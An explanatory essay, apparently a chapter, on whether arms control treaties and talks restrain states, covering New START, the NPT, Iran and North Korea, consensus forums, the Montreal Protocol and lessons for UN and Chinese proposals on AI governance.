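Governments keep most of the treaties they sign, but the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that this may be because most treaties require little of them. They were responding to scholars who had concluded that enforcement hardly matters. Downs and his colleagues called an agreement "deep" if it makes states act very differently from how they would have acted without it, and argued that deep agreements need stronger enforcement.

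The earlier example of a repeated prisoner's dilemma shows why. A state got 4 a year from mutual restraint, 2 from a mutual race and 5 in the year it cheated, and restraint held if *w*, the weight it gave to next year's payoff, was at least 1/3. If a stricter treaty raises the gain from cheating from 5 to 7 and changes nothing else, restraint requires 4 ≥ 7(1 − *w*) + 2*w*, so *w* must be at least 3/5. Good compliance with easy treaties is therefore poor evidence that governments would comply with a hard one.

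New START was fairly shallow by this standard, though it required some cuts by both sides. The United States had to remove 187 warheads, or about 11 per cent of its March 2012 total, and more than 100 missiles and bombers. Russia's count rose to 1,796 warheads in September 2016 and then fell to 1,444 by the deadline in February 2018. Russia was scrapping old missiles that carried many warheads each, so its count might have fallen without the treaty.

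The inspections are easier to attribute to the treaty, because neither government would have let the other's officers count the warheads on its missiles unless an agreement gave it the same right.

### Did the Non-Proliferation Treaty stop anyone?

In 1963 President Kennedy said that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them now. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which came into force in 1970, the five states that had tested a bomb before 1967 may keep their weapons but must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons. India, Israel and Pakistan, which all have them, never joined.

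That pattern could appear even if the treaty had no effect. Suppose 80 of 100 states have little interest in the bomb and a 1 per cent chance of ever seeking one, while the other 20 are tempted and have a 50 per cent chance. If 75 of the uninterested states join but only 5 of the tempted ones do, about 4 per cent of members will seek a bomb, compared with about 38 per cent of non-members. The treaty would seem to cut the risk to about a ninth.

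South Africa decided to disarm before it joined the NPT in 1991. It had built six nuclear bombs, and it dismantled them as apartheid was ending. Membership did not cause that decision, but it let inspectors confirm that the bombs were gone, which other governments might not have believed otherwise.

In 2016, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for selection. They used each government's record of joining other treaties to estimate how willing it was to make such commitments, and accounted for this when comparing members of the NPT with non-members. Members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

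This is better evidence than the raw comparison, but it does not remove the problem. A government can willingly sign treaties on trade or human rights and still want a bomb, which its record on those treaties would not reveal. In addition, almost every state had joined the NPT by the late 1990s, which left very few non-members for comparison.

Even if NPT members did restrain themselves, the threat of punishment may have mattered more than their promise. Coe and Vaynman argued in an earlier article that the treaty worked rather like a cartel, with the superpowers cooperating to keep others out. In the mid-1970s South Korea was secretly working towards a bomb. It ratified the treaty in 1975 under foreign pressure, and dropped a plan to buy a French reprocessing plant, which could have produced plutonium, after the United States threatened their wider relationship. The treaty gave the United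 States a rule to cite, but the threat had force because South Korea depended on American troops.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses a system called safeguards to check whether NPT members keep their promises. A state declares all its nuclear material and where it is kept. Inspectors then measure the material, compare it with the state's accounts, and use seals and cameras to detect whether anyone moves it between visits. They aim to notice in time if a "significant quantity" is missing, which means 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Either amount is roughly what a state would need for a first bomb.

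This system depends on states declaring their nuclear material honestly. Before 1991, inspectors visited Iraq's declared reactors at Tuwaitha about twice a year and found no material missing. Meanwhile, Iraq was working on uranium enrichment in other buildings on the same site and constructing larger plants elsewhere. In practice, inspectors went only to places where Iraq had declared nuclear material. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, its scientists also began a crash programme to extract the uranium from the safeguarded reactor fuel and make a bomb before inspectors could react, but the Gulf War stopped them.

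The IAEA's governing board approved a remedy, the Additional Protocol, in May 1997. A state that accepts it must also describe its uranium mines, its nuclear research and its manufacture of equipment such as centrifuges. Inspectors can visit places with no declared nuclear material, usually at 24 hours' notice, and take dust samples that may reveal traces of enrichment. More than 140 states have brought the protocol into force, but it is voluntary, and a state with a hidden programme has the most reason to refuse it.

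Better detection did not stop North Korea either. In 1992 inspectors analysed samples from its plutonium plant and found that it had separated plutonium more often than it had admitted. North Korea refused further access, agreed to freeze its plants in 1994, announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. In the 14 years between the inspectors' discovery and the test, no government found a punishment that was both strong enough to change North Korea's policy and safe enough to use.

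### Leaving the ABM and INF treaties

Nuclear treaties also let their members leave. A party could withdraw from New START if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its "supreme interests", according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START Fact Sheet* (2017). The party judged this for itself and had to give three months' notice. The ABM Treaty of 1972 and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 had similar clauses that required six months' notice.

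President George W. Bush used the ABM Treaty's withdrawal clause in December 2001, and the United States left the treaty in June 2002. He wanted to defend the country against a few missiles from a state such as North Korea or Iran, and the treaty forbade a nationwide defence of any size. He did not accuse Russia of cheating. By 2017 the United States had 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, fewer than the 100 that the treaty had allowed at a single site, but they were meant to protect the whole country.

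The arms race that the treaty's supporters feared did not follow at once. Russia announced that it was no longer bound by START II, which had never come into force, but it signed a new agreement on deployed warheads in May 2002 and kept reducing its arsenal for years. In 2018 President Putin presented several new weapons, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile, as an answer to American missile defences. It is hard to say how many of them Russia would have built anyway. The 44 interceptors could have stopped only a small part of a Russian attack, so Moscow was probably worried about what the United States might build next.

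The INF Treaty, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, ended after the United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing one. Russia denied it and complained that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could also fire banned cruise missiles. The treaty's inspections had stopped as planned in 2001, after both sides had destroyed their banned missiles, so no inspectors were in place to examine either complaint. The Trump administration gave notice of withdrawal in February 2019, and the United States left the treaty that August.

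China's missiles also gave Washington a reason to leave the INF Treaty, one that no Russian concession could have removed. China had never signed the treaty, and in 2017 the American commander in the Pacific told Congress that about 95 per cent of China's land-based missile force would have violated it. The treaty had suited both Washington and Moscow in 1987, but it looked worse to Washington once China had built these missiles.

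### Suspension and expiry of New START

The United States and Russia stopped inspecting each other's bases under New START in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022, six months after it invaded Ukraine, Russia refused to let American inspectors return. Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty on 21 February 2023, blaming Western support for Ukraine. The treaty had no provision for suspension, and the United States called the move legally invalid.

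Russia said that it would keep to the numerical limits. The United States made the same promise but withheld its own data, notices and access for inspectors, and said it would reverse these steps if Russia returned to the treaty (U.S. State Department, 2023). The arrangement was now close to one of the unchecked promises described earlier. Russia's last declared total was 1,549 warheads, one below the limit. The U.S. State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025) says that the United States could not determine whether Russia had stayed within the limit of 1,550 during 2024, because Russia had started so close to it and was no longer sharing data.

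Olof Palme had warned governments against treating arms talks as a reward for good behaviour, but the United States and Russia both did so over Ukraine. Washington broke off its strategic stability dialogue with Moscow after the invasion, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). In 2023 Washington offered to discuss a successor to New START without preconditions. NTI's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* states that Russia reportedly declined that December.

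The treaty allowed only one extension, which Biden and Putin had used in 2021, so it was due to end on 5 February 2026. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep observing its limits after that date. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, wrote in the association's *Trump, Xi, Putin Failing to Tackle the Nuclear Threat* (2026) that Trump had failed to respond, but two months later, in its *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), that Trump had rejected the offer. The limits lapsed, and the Trump administration called for a new era of arms control that would include China.

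The expiry will eventually show how much the treaty restrained the two countries. If both now load spare warheads onto their missiles, the limit was probably holding them back. Otherwise, they may not have wanted more than it allowed. The United States has about 1,930 warheads in reserve, according to SIPRI figures in The Washington Times (2026), so it could deploy more without building any.

### The Iran deal, with inspectors and without

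Iran gives the clearest view of what an agreement changed, because one country lived first with tight limits and then without them.

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from sanctions. It agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, far below the roughly 90 per cent typical of a bomb, and to keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium. It also removed about two thirds of its centrifuges. American officials estimated that Iran would then need about a year to produce enough material for one bomb, instead of two or three months. Iran applied the Additional Protocol, and the IAEA monitored its enrichment plants continuously.

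The IAEA was still reporting that Iran was keeping to the nuclear limits when President Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018. He objected to terms that better inspection could not have changed: some limits would expire within 10 to 15 years, and the deal did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups.

Iran stayed within the limits for about another year and then began to exceed them. It stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021 and began enriching uranium to 60 per cent that April. By June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms at that level, enough for about ten bombs by the IAEA's measure if enriched further.

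The timing is strong evidence that the deal restrained Iran, since the same government had far less enriched uranium under the agreement than a few years later. It does not prove that the restraint would have lasted. Critics can argue that Iran was waiting for the limits to expire, and supporters can reply that until then it would have been years further from a bomb.

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared that Iran had breached its safeguards obligations, over undeclared nuclear material at old sites. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and on 22 June the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites. Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency, and some Iranian officials accused it of helping to prepare the attack. In September UN sanctions came back into force at the request of Britain, France and Germany. In November the IAEA said it had not been able to verify Iran's stock of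 uranium enriched to 60 per cent since the strikes.

War between the United States and Iran followed in late February 2026. In November, Bonnie Glaser still described it as a war that leaders had yet to end, in the German Marshall Fund's *The Trump-Xi-Putin Trilateral*.

The US withdrawal from the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 is a discouraging precedent for other governments. Coe and Vaynman's model covers the risk that inspectors will learn something that makes an attack worthwhile for the monitoring state. But the United States left because an election had changed what its government wanted. A state considering whether to accept inspectors therefore also has to guess who will govern its rival in four or eight years, which inspections cannot reveal.

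### Why three is harder than two

The United States and Russia each have more than 5,000 nuclear warheads, including retired ones, and China has more than 600. Excluding retired warheads, Portal Obronny's *Kontrola zbrojeń po New START*, citing the Council on Foreign Relations, gives 3,700 for the United States, 4,400 for Russia and about 600 for China. China's arsenal is growing by about 100 warheads a year. At that rate, it would reach 1,000 in about four years but take 31 years to match the current American stockpile of 3,700.

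A freeze would leave China with about a sixth as many weapons as the United States. Equal limits would require the United States and Russia to cut their arsenals by more than 80 per cent, or allow China to build thousands of weapons. Chinese officials say that the countries with the largest arsenals have a "special and primary" responsibility to disarm first. The Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* describes this as a formula that Beijing has used to avoid serious talks. That may be so, but China does have far fewer weapons than either country.

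Inspection is also more dangerous for the smaller power. Suppose an attacker who knows where every weapon is can destroy 90 per cent of them. A state with 3,700 warheads would have 370 left, and one with 600 would have 60, which a missile shield might then reduce further. China promises not to use nuclear weapons first, so it needs enough of them to survive an attack, and hiding them is one way to protect them. Portal Obronny concludes that China's resistance to numerical limits and data exchanges follows from this doctrine, and that a more attractive offer would not remove it. That is probably too strong, since a larger arsenal, or limits on American missile defences, would make secrecy less important to China.

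Two rivals can both accept parity, but a third can also make their demands incompatible. If the United States insists on at least as many warheads as Russia and China combined, then *A* ≥ *R* + *C*, where *A*, *R* and *C* are the American, Russian and Chinese totals. If Russia insists on at least as many as the United States, then *R* ≥ *A*. Together these require *A* ≥ *A* + *C*, which is possible only if China has no warheads.

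The governments could avoid the problem by not insisting on matching their two opponents' combined total. A smaller arsenal can deter both, as long as enough weapons would survive an attack by both. But Russian officials have made a similar demand, arguing that Britain and France should take part in any multilateral talks because they are American allies.

### The Shenzhen summit

Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, in the first summit between the three countries' leaders. The Star's *US unlikely to convince China to join new nuclear arms control agreement* (2026) had reported in March that experts saw little chance of bringing China into a deal soon.

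The leaders talked for about 80 minutes and issued a four-point declaration, which Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives in full. Three points concerned reform of the United Nations, supplies of refined fuel and the powers of the International Criminal Court. In the fourth, they repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 statement about nuclear war and announced "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons".

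They set no date for the dialogue, named no delegations, and did not mention warhead limits, inspections or a replacement for New START. Putin acknowledged afterwards that the declaration had no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply with it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

Xi also proposed regular high-level exchanges and a crisis communication mechanism for the three powers, as Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*. Neither proposal appears in the declaration. "As long as dialogue does not stop, doors remain open", Xi said, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin conclude historic summit* (2026).

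There were faint signs of bargaining over numbers. Trump told Fox News that morning that the Chinese would agree to stop building if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons, which he said would be hard for him. The figure comes only from Trump. The Arms Control Association noted that Xi's published remarks did not repeat China's usual demand for deep American and Russian cuts before it joins any talks, though the omission is weak evidence of a new policy.

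Kimball judged the nuclear part of the declaration "useful but woefully insufficient". The three countries had made the same statement about nuclear war in 2022, jointly with Britain and France, but had also said then that they wanted a world without nuclear weapons, an aim they left out in 2026. Kimball pointed out that the five countries' formal dialogue on nuclear matters, which began in 2010, has produced no tangible results on arms control. He wants all five to freeze the size of their forces while the United States and Russia negotiate a successor to New START.

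Glaser was more hopeful. She thought cuts were unlikely but a dialogue on risk was achievable, because the three could discuss crisis communication, new technologies and their suspicions about each other's nuclear tests without addressing the size of China's arsenal. An opinion piece in Eurasia Review, *Shenzhen Gave The Arms Race Its First Brake Since New START*, went further and argued that there had been no channel at all in February. That overstates the change, because American officials say they have been quietly meeting Chinese officials this year on the sidelines of the five-power dialogue.

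The most practical suggestion is for the United States and China to agree to exchange launch notices with each other, as each already does with Russia. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* proposes an agreement among all three countries, and a Chinese centre to match the two Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. China has rejected calls for a new agreement, but it voluntarily gave warning of missile tests over the Pacific in 2024 and 2026, so it seems to see some value in the practice.

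The same article suggests that all three could voluntarily accept New START's old limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. China is unlikely to exceed that limit even if it fills all its launchers. The promise would be shallow by the standard of Downs and his colleagues, and it might not last without inspection. But China would be accepting a numerical limit for the first time, and later negotiators could then try to lower it.

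China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said after the summit that the three countries would keep coordinating at the working level. A week later, Putin's aide Yuri Ushakov said no separate three-way consultations on nuclear risks were planned yet, though the foreign ministries could arrange further steps themselves, according to *Россия, США и Китай продолжат диалог по снижению ядерных рисков* (2026), from the Russian news agency Bashinform.

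## When talks continue without agreement

The leaders who met in Shenzhen promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no limits on weapons. Rivals have held many such dialogues before. Some stopped because of an unrelated dispute, some continued while one participant built a bomb, and others met every year but could not decide anything because each member had a veto.

### Cancelling talks to make a point

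In August 2022 the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, Nancy Pelosi, visited Taiwan, which China claims. *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022) lists eight measures China took in response. China cancelled talks between regional military commanders, talks on defence policy, and meetings on safety at sea. It also suspended cooperation on climate change, drugs, crime and illegal migration. The White House said some other military channels stayed open, according to PBS's *China cuts off vital US contacts over Pelosi Taiwan visit*.

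China cancelled the safety meetings during the two years in which the Pentagon counted more risky intercepts than in the previous decade.

Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to restore military contacts, and the defence policy talks resumed at the Pentagon on 8–9 January 2024 (Kuramitsu 2024, *China, U.S. Restore Military Communications*). The previous round was in September 2021, according to the U.S. Air Force's *U.S., Chinese military officials resume talks on operational safety*, so at one round a year the two sides missed two rounds. China does not appear to have gained any concession on Taiwan in return for resuming the talks.

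Nuclear talks stopped in a similar way. American and Chinese officials held a rare meeting on arms control in Washington on 6 November 2023. On 17 July 2024 a Chinese spokesman, Lin Jian, said that Beijing would hold off on another round because the United States kept selling arms to Taiwan. His condition for resuming was that Washington respect China's "core interests" (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2024*, 2024). *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (Liang, 2024) lists four sales, together worth about $1 billion, that the US government had approved since the November meeting. The State Department replied that linking the two subjects undermined strategic stability.

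Suppose the nuclear talks were worth 3 to the United States and 1 to China, while arming Taiwan was worth 5 to the United States. If China threatened to stop the talks unless the arms sales ended, the United States would lose 3 by refusing and 5 by agreeing, so it would keep selling arms and both countries would lose the talks. Such a threat works only when the other government values the talks more than what it would have to give up to keep them.

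China may have stopped the talks anyway because it had little to lose. It relies partly on secrecy to protect its smaller arsenal, and its officials suspect that safety rules make American patrols easier. Stopping the talks was therefore a weak signal of how strongly China felt about Taiwan, since a government that cared much less could have done the same. The United States has also cut off talks in protest, as it did with Russia over Ukraine.

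The Super Intelligence Dialogue could easily stop in the same way. It grew out of trade negotiations, so a quarrel over tariffs or chips could interrupt it, as could one over Taiwan. The two governments could protect the incident channel by agreeing in advance to keep it open whatever happens to the rest of the talks.

### North Korea with a freeze, and without one

North Korea was in talks or under an agreement with the United States for most of the 12 years before its first nuclear test. In the Agreed Framework, signed in Geneva on 21 October 1994, it promised to freeze its plutonium programme. It shut down a small reactor at Yongbyon and the plant that separated plutonium from used fuel, and stopped building two larger reactors. About 8,000 used fuel rods, containing roughly 25 to 30 kilograms of plutonium, went into storage monitored by inspectors.

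In return, the United States promised to arrange for two modern power reactors by a target date of 2003, and to supply 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year until the first reactor was ready. Both governments also promised to move towards normal relations.

The freeze lasted eight years. In the late 1990s, however, North Korea secretly obtained centrifuge technology from the network of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist. Centrifuges could enrich uranium, giving it a second route to a bomb. In October 2002 an American envoy, James Kelly, confronted North Korean officials with intelligence about the programme. His team understood the officials to have admitted it, but North Korea later denied this. The United States and its partners stopped supplying oil. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December, restarted the reactor and separated the plutonium in the stored rods.

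Each side blames the other for breaking the framework. The United States argues that North Korea had agreed to carry out a 1992 declaration with South Korea, in which both countries gave up uranium enrichment. Washington never delivered what it had promised, North Korea argues. Workers poured the first concrete for the new reactors only in August 2002, the oil often came late, and the United States lifted few sanctions. President Bush had also called North Korea part of an "axis of evil" in January 2002.

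The centrifuge purchases began before Bush took office, so his hostility can't explain them. But the American delays also began before he took office, because opponents of the deal won control of Congress within three weeks of its signature.

American officials also overstated what they knew. In November 2002 the CIA told Congress that North Korea was building a plant that could make enough uranium for two or more bombs a year. By 2007 intelligence officials had only moderate confidence that the programme was continuing. In 2010 North Korea showed a visiting American physicist, Siegfried Hecker, a hall with about 2,000 centrifuges. That settled part of the question, but nobody outside the country knows how far the work had got by 2002.

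A new set of negotiations, the Six-Party Talks, opened in Beijing in August 2003 and included China, South Korea, Japan and Russia. In September 2005 North Korea promised to abandon all its nuclear weapons and programmes, but the promise had no timetable. That month the US Treasury accused a bank in Macau of laundering North Korean money, and the local authorities froze about $25 million. North Korea stayed away from the talks after November and exploded its first nuclear device on 9 October 2006.

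| | Agreed Framework, 1994–2002 | Six-Party Talks, 2003 to the 2006 test |
|---|---|---|
| Limits in force | A freeze on plutonium production | None |
| Inspectors | At Yongbyon throughout | None |
| Plutonium separated | None that anyone has found | Enough to bring the total to 40–50 kg, by Hecker's estimate |
| Uranium enrichment | Secret purchases | Probably continued |

Defenders of the Agreed Framework argue that it kept North Korea from producing much more plutonium. The small reactor could make about 6 kilograms a year, so eight more years of operation would have produced about 48 kilograms. With the material in the stored rods, North Korea might have had roughly 75 kilograms more by 2002, or about nine bombs' worth at 8 kilograms each. By a common estimate, the two unfinished reactors could have made another 275 kilograms a year. They decayed so badly during the freeze that North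 Korea never completed them, so part of the benefit continued after the agreement ended.

All of this is evidence for an inspected freeze, which the governments got through talks. The later talks brought no freeze before the test, and North Korea gained time to accumulate plutonium while they went on. It would probably have accumulated plutonium without talks too, since none of the other five governments had a better plan that they were willing to carry out.

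### When officials protect the process

In his foreword to Dodge's August 2026 study for the National Institute for Public Policy, Keith Payne warns more generally that if officials believe negotiating will in itself make an enemy friendlier, they will care more about continuing the talks than about whether the enemy complies. He claims that Washington is therefore usually "loath to call out" violations and often keeps observing an agreement long after its opponent has stopped.

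Dodge adds a domestic motive. A government that has celebrated an agreement does not want to tell voters that the agreement has failed, or ask them to pay for new weapons. Negotiators also want to defend their own work. One of her examples is Thomas Phillips, a British naval planner who had helped negotiate a naval agreement with Germany. When people questioned the announced size of the battleship Bismarck, he replied that Britain's main safeguard was the good faith of the signatories. Germany had declared 35,000 tons, but the ship displaced 41,700, or 19 per cent more. The Admiralty accepted the true figure only after the ship was sunk.

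More recent American governments were slow too. Dodge notes that Washington spent at least a year raising its concerns with Moscow before it publicly accused Russia in 2014 of violating the 1987 missile treaty. It then took two more years to call a meeting of the treaty's commission for such disputes.

The North Korean case offers some support for this charge. In early 2000 President Clinton could not certify to Congress that North Korea was not seeking to enrich uranium, so he used a waiver to continue the oil shipments. But in 2002 the Bush administration did roughly what the critics recommend, and the result was worse. It confronted North Korea over a uranium programme of unknown size and stopped the shipments. North Korea then ended the freeze on a plutonium programme that the inspectors had been watching.

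Dodge quotes the American strategist Fred Iklé, who asked in the early 1960s, "After Detection: What?" Iklé thought that detecting a violation achieves little unless the violator then faces consequences. He was warning against complacency, but his question also applies to governments that want to leave an agreement. If the agreement still restrains something dangerous, ending it may punish the wrong side, so its members need smaller penalties that they can use while it continues.

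The 1972 treaty on missile defence shows that a government can accuse its rival of breaking a treaty without withdrawing from it. American intelligence discovered a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk in 1983, and the Reagan administration declared it a violation in 1985. Moscow admitted the violation in 1989 and later took the radar down. Dodge credits political change in Moscow rather than American pressure, and she is probably right about the timing. But without the treaty, the radar would have been legal and Moscow would have had no violation to admit.

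Some of Dodge's remedies would suit a government that wanted to keep negotiating. She proposes that every American negotiating team have a "red team" of advisers who look for wishful thinking. She also wants Congress to ask, before it approves a treaty, which violations are most likely and how the government would respond to each. She thinks, though, that the United States would probably be safer without the kind of arms control treaties it has usually negotiated.

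Supporters of long negotiations also argue that a standing channel will be ready when politics change. NATO and the Warsaw Pact talked in Vienna about troop cuts from 1973 to February 1989 without reaching an agreement. They could not even agree on how many soldiers the Warsaw Pact had. New talks on conventional forces opened the next month and produced a treaty in November 1990. The diplomats had spent 15 years learning the subject, which must have helped, but Gorbachev's decision to accept deep cuts was much more important.

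### Forums that need everyone's consent

The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which critics often cite as a waste of time, provides the strongest evidence for keeping a channel open. It has 65 member states and takes every decision by consensus. In 1976 its predecessor set up a group of scientists to work out how a worldwide network of seismographs could detect nuclear tests. The group kept working and ran trials of the network during years when governments refused to negotiate a test ban. When negotiations opened in 1994, much of the design for a monitoring system already existed, and diplomats finished the text of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996.

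India then refused its consent. Australia took the text to the UN General Assembly, where a majority was enough, and it passed by 158 votes to 3. The treaty has still not come into force, because 44 named states must ratify it first and several of them, including the United States and China, have not.

The conference has not negotiated a treaty since. Its members need consensus even to adopt a programme of work for the year, so any of them can prevent talks from starting. For many years the main proposal was to ban the production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. In May 2009 the members agreed on a programme that included negotiations on this ban, but Pakistan blocked the steps needed to begin. Pakistan feared that the ban would preserve an advantage for India because it would not cover existing stocks.

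Consensus is harder to reach in a larger forum. Suppose each member has a 2 per cent chance of objecting to a text, independently of the others. In a conference of 65 states, the chance that nobody objects is 0.98⁶⁵, or about 27 per cent. With 191 states, the number of parties to the NPT (United Nations, *Eleventh NPT Review Conference*, 2026), it is about 2 per cent. Real objections are not independent, and diplomats rewrite texts to remove them, though this tends to weaken the texts.

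The NPT's members normally review the treaty every five years, and they last agreed on a substantive final document in 2010. In 2015 the United States rejected a plan for a conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 Russia objected to references to Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, which Russian troops had occupied.

The 2026 conference also ended without agreement, on 22 May in New York. Flatoff and Kimball report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) that the draft shrank from 13 pages to eight during four weeks of talks. The main obstacle was a dispute over a sentence saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Diplomats told them that the United States insisted on naming Iran. Iran refused, and complained that the text no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. The conference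 president, Do Hung Viet, saw no consensus and did not put the draft forward. He then sought agreement on improving the review process, but Russia, China and Iran blocked that, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

The conference might not have changed much even if it had succeeded. The five recognised nuclear powers disagreed about one another's arsenals but worked together to remove specific commitments on disarmament. The remaining text called on them to engage in "constructive dialogue", which could "facilitate future arms control discussions". Elbahtimy, who watched the conference's final day, recalls in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (2026) that the public clashes of 2015 and 2022 also hid widespread disappointment with weak drafts.

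The NPT remains in force even when its members fail to agree on a document, and it survived failed conferences in 1980, 1990 and 2005. Viet nevertheless called a third failure in a row "disastrous". Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, judged that governments still support the treaty strongly in words but do too little to carry it out. If that is right, the deadlock results mainly from what the nuclear powers want, and new voting rules would not end it.

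Governments that wanted disarmament treaties have sometimes left the consensus forums and negotiated them elsewhere. They banned anti-personnel landmines in 1997, cluster munitions in 2008 and nuclear weapons in 2017. The United States, Russia and China have joined none of these treaties. Negotiating without the consent of every major power can avoid a deadlock, but the most heavily armed states may ignore the resulting rules.

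### How the ozone talks produced binding rules

The countries that negotiated over the ozone layer avoided this problem. The layer blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer, and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying it. In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and further meetings but did not limit any chemical. Two years later they added the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. At later meetings they agreed to phase out CFCs completely by 1996, and by 2010 in developing countries. The world has now cut its use of ozone-depleting chemicals by about 99 per cent.

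An unusual voting procedure made it possible to tighten the rules quickly. If the members cannot agree on a faster timetable for a chemical that the protocol already covers, a two-thirds majority can adopt one. Since 1990, that majority has had to include most of the developing countries voting and most of the others. The new timetable then binds every member, including those that voted against it, without further ratification. The members have always adopted these changes by consensus, but a government that knows it can be outvoted has less to gain by holding out. Adding a new chemical still requires an amendment that each state must ratify.

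Members of the Montreal Protocol stopped buying CFCs from countries that stayed outside it, and later stopped selling CFCs to them. Suppose a country that stays out saves 2 units of money by not switching chemicals but loses 3*s* units because of the trade restrictions, where *s* is the members' share of world trade. Joining is better once *s* is above two thirds. If other countries pay half the cost of switching, staying out saves only 1 unit, and joining is better once *s* is above one third.

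The protocol also protected the countries that joined early. It took effect only after states responsible for at least two thirds of the world's consumption had ratified it, so no country had to give up CFCs while most of its competitors kept using them.

Compensation brought the large developing countries into the protocol. In 1990 the members created a fund, paid for by industrial countries, to cover the extra cost of switching. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after both had held out for better terms. The fund has since received more than $4 billion.

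DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, began to support international limits in 1986 and announced in 1988 that it would stop making the chemicals. It was developing substitutes and could expect to sell more of them if CFCs were no longer used anywhere.

All this worked on CFCs, an easier problem than arms control. A US government analysis from the 1980s estimated that cutting CFCs would cost the country about $21 billion and bring benefits of about $1.4 trillion if it acted alone, or about $3.6 trillion if other countries joined in. Most of the benefit came from preventing deaths from skin cancer. The United States, the largest economy, therefore stood to gain by cutting CFCs whatever other countries did, whereas in the earlier games a state that held back while its rival raced got the worst outcome.

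Members could also respond to cheating without leaving the treaty or putting it at risk. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising for several years. Data from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities cracked down on illegal production, and emissions fell again.

### What the AI forums have and lack

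The UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members who serve as individuals, and it summarises the evidence each year without prescribing policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of governments, companies and others, which ends with a summary by its co-chairs. Both cover only non-military AI. The Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

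In Shanghai in July 2025, China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a separate World AI Cooperation Organization and emphasised wider access to AI for developing countries. In July 2026 Xi called for shared governance rules and technical standards, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

| What helped on ozone | UN Dialogue and scientific panel | China's proposed organisation |
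|---|---|---|
| A framework treaty to which members could add limits | A General Assembly resolution, which binds nobody | An organisation to coordinate policy, with no limits in the original proposal |
| Votes that could tighten the rules for everyone | No rules to tighten | No such power in the proposal |
| Trade restrictions on outsiders | None | None |
| A fund to pay for compliance | Discussion of money for access to AI | Help with access to AI |
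| Substitutes for the dangerous product | Outside its control | Outside its control |

The Vienna Convention set no limits at first either, so it is too early to conclude that a body created in 2025 has failed. The UN's AI panel could play the role that scientific assessments played in protecting the ozone layer, when each new assessment gave governments a reason to meet again and tighten the timetable. But the ozone scientists reported to members who could change binding rules, while the Dialogue can only discuss the AI panel's findings.

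UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called for a $3 billion fund to help developing countries with AI skills, data and computing power. Unlike the ozone fund, which paid countries to stop using ozone-depleting chemicals, this fund would help countries use more AI. It might still persuade governments to join an agreement if they had to accept safety rules in return for the money.

Substitutes are the hardest feature of the ozone case to copy for AI. DuPont could sell a different gas for the same refrigerator. A company that gave up its most capable AI system would need a safer one that customers found about as useful, and nobody can yet guarantee that such a system would be safe. Better safety techniques would bring AI closer to the ozone case, because companies could then accept limits without losing most of their sales.

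The United States does not currently want global rules for AI. President Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November that "We oppose any form of globalist regulation", according to Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). In the same speech he called AI "almost completely good" but said its bad elements needed careful management. The day before, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had called the lack of global governance an "enormous risk", according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*.

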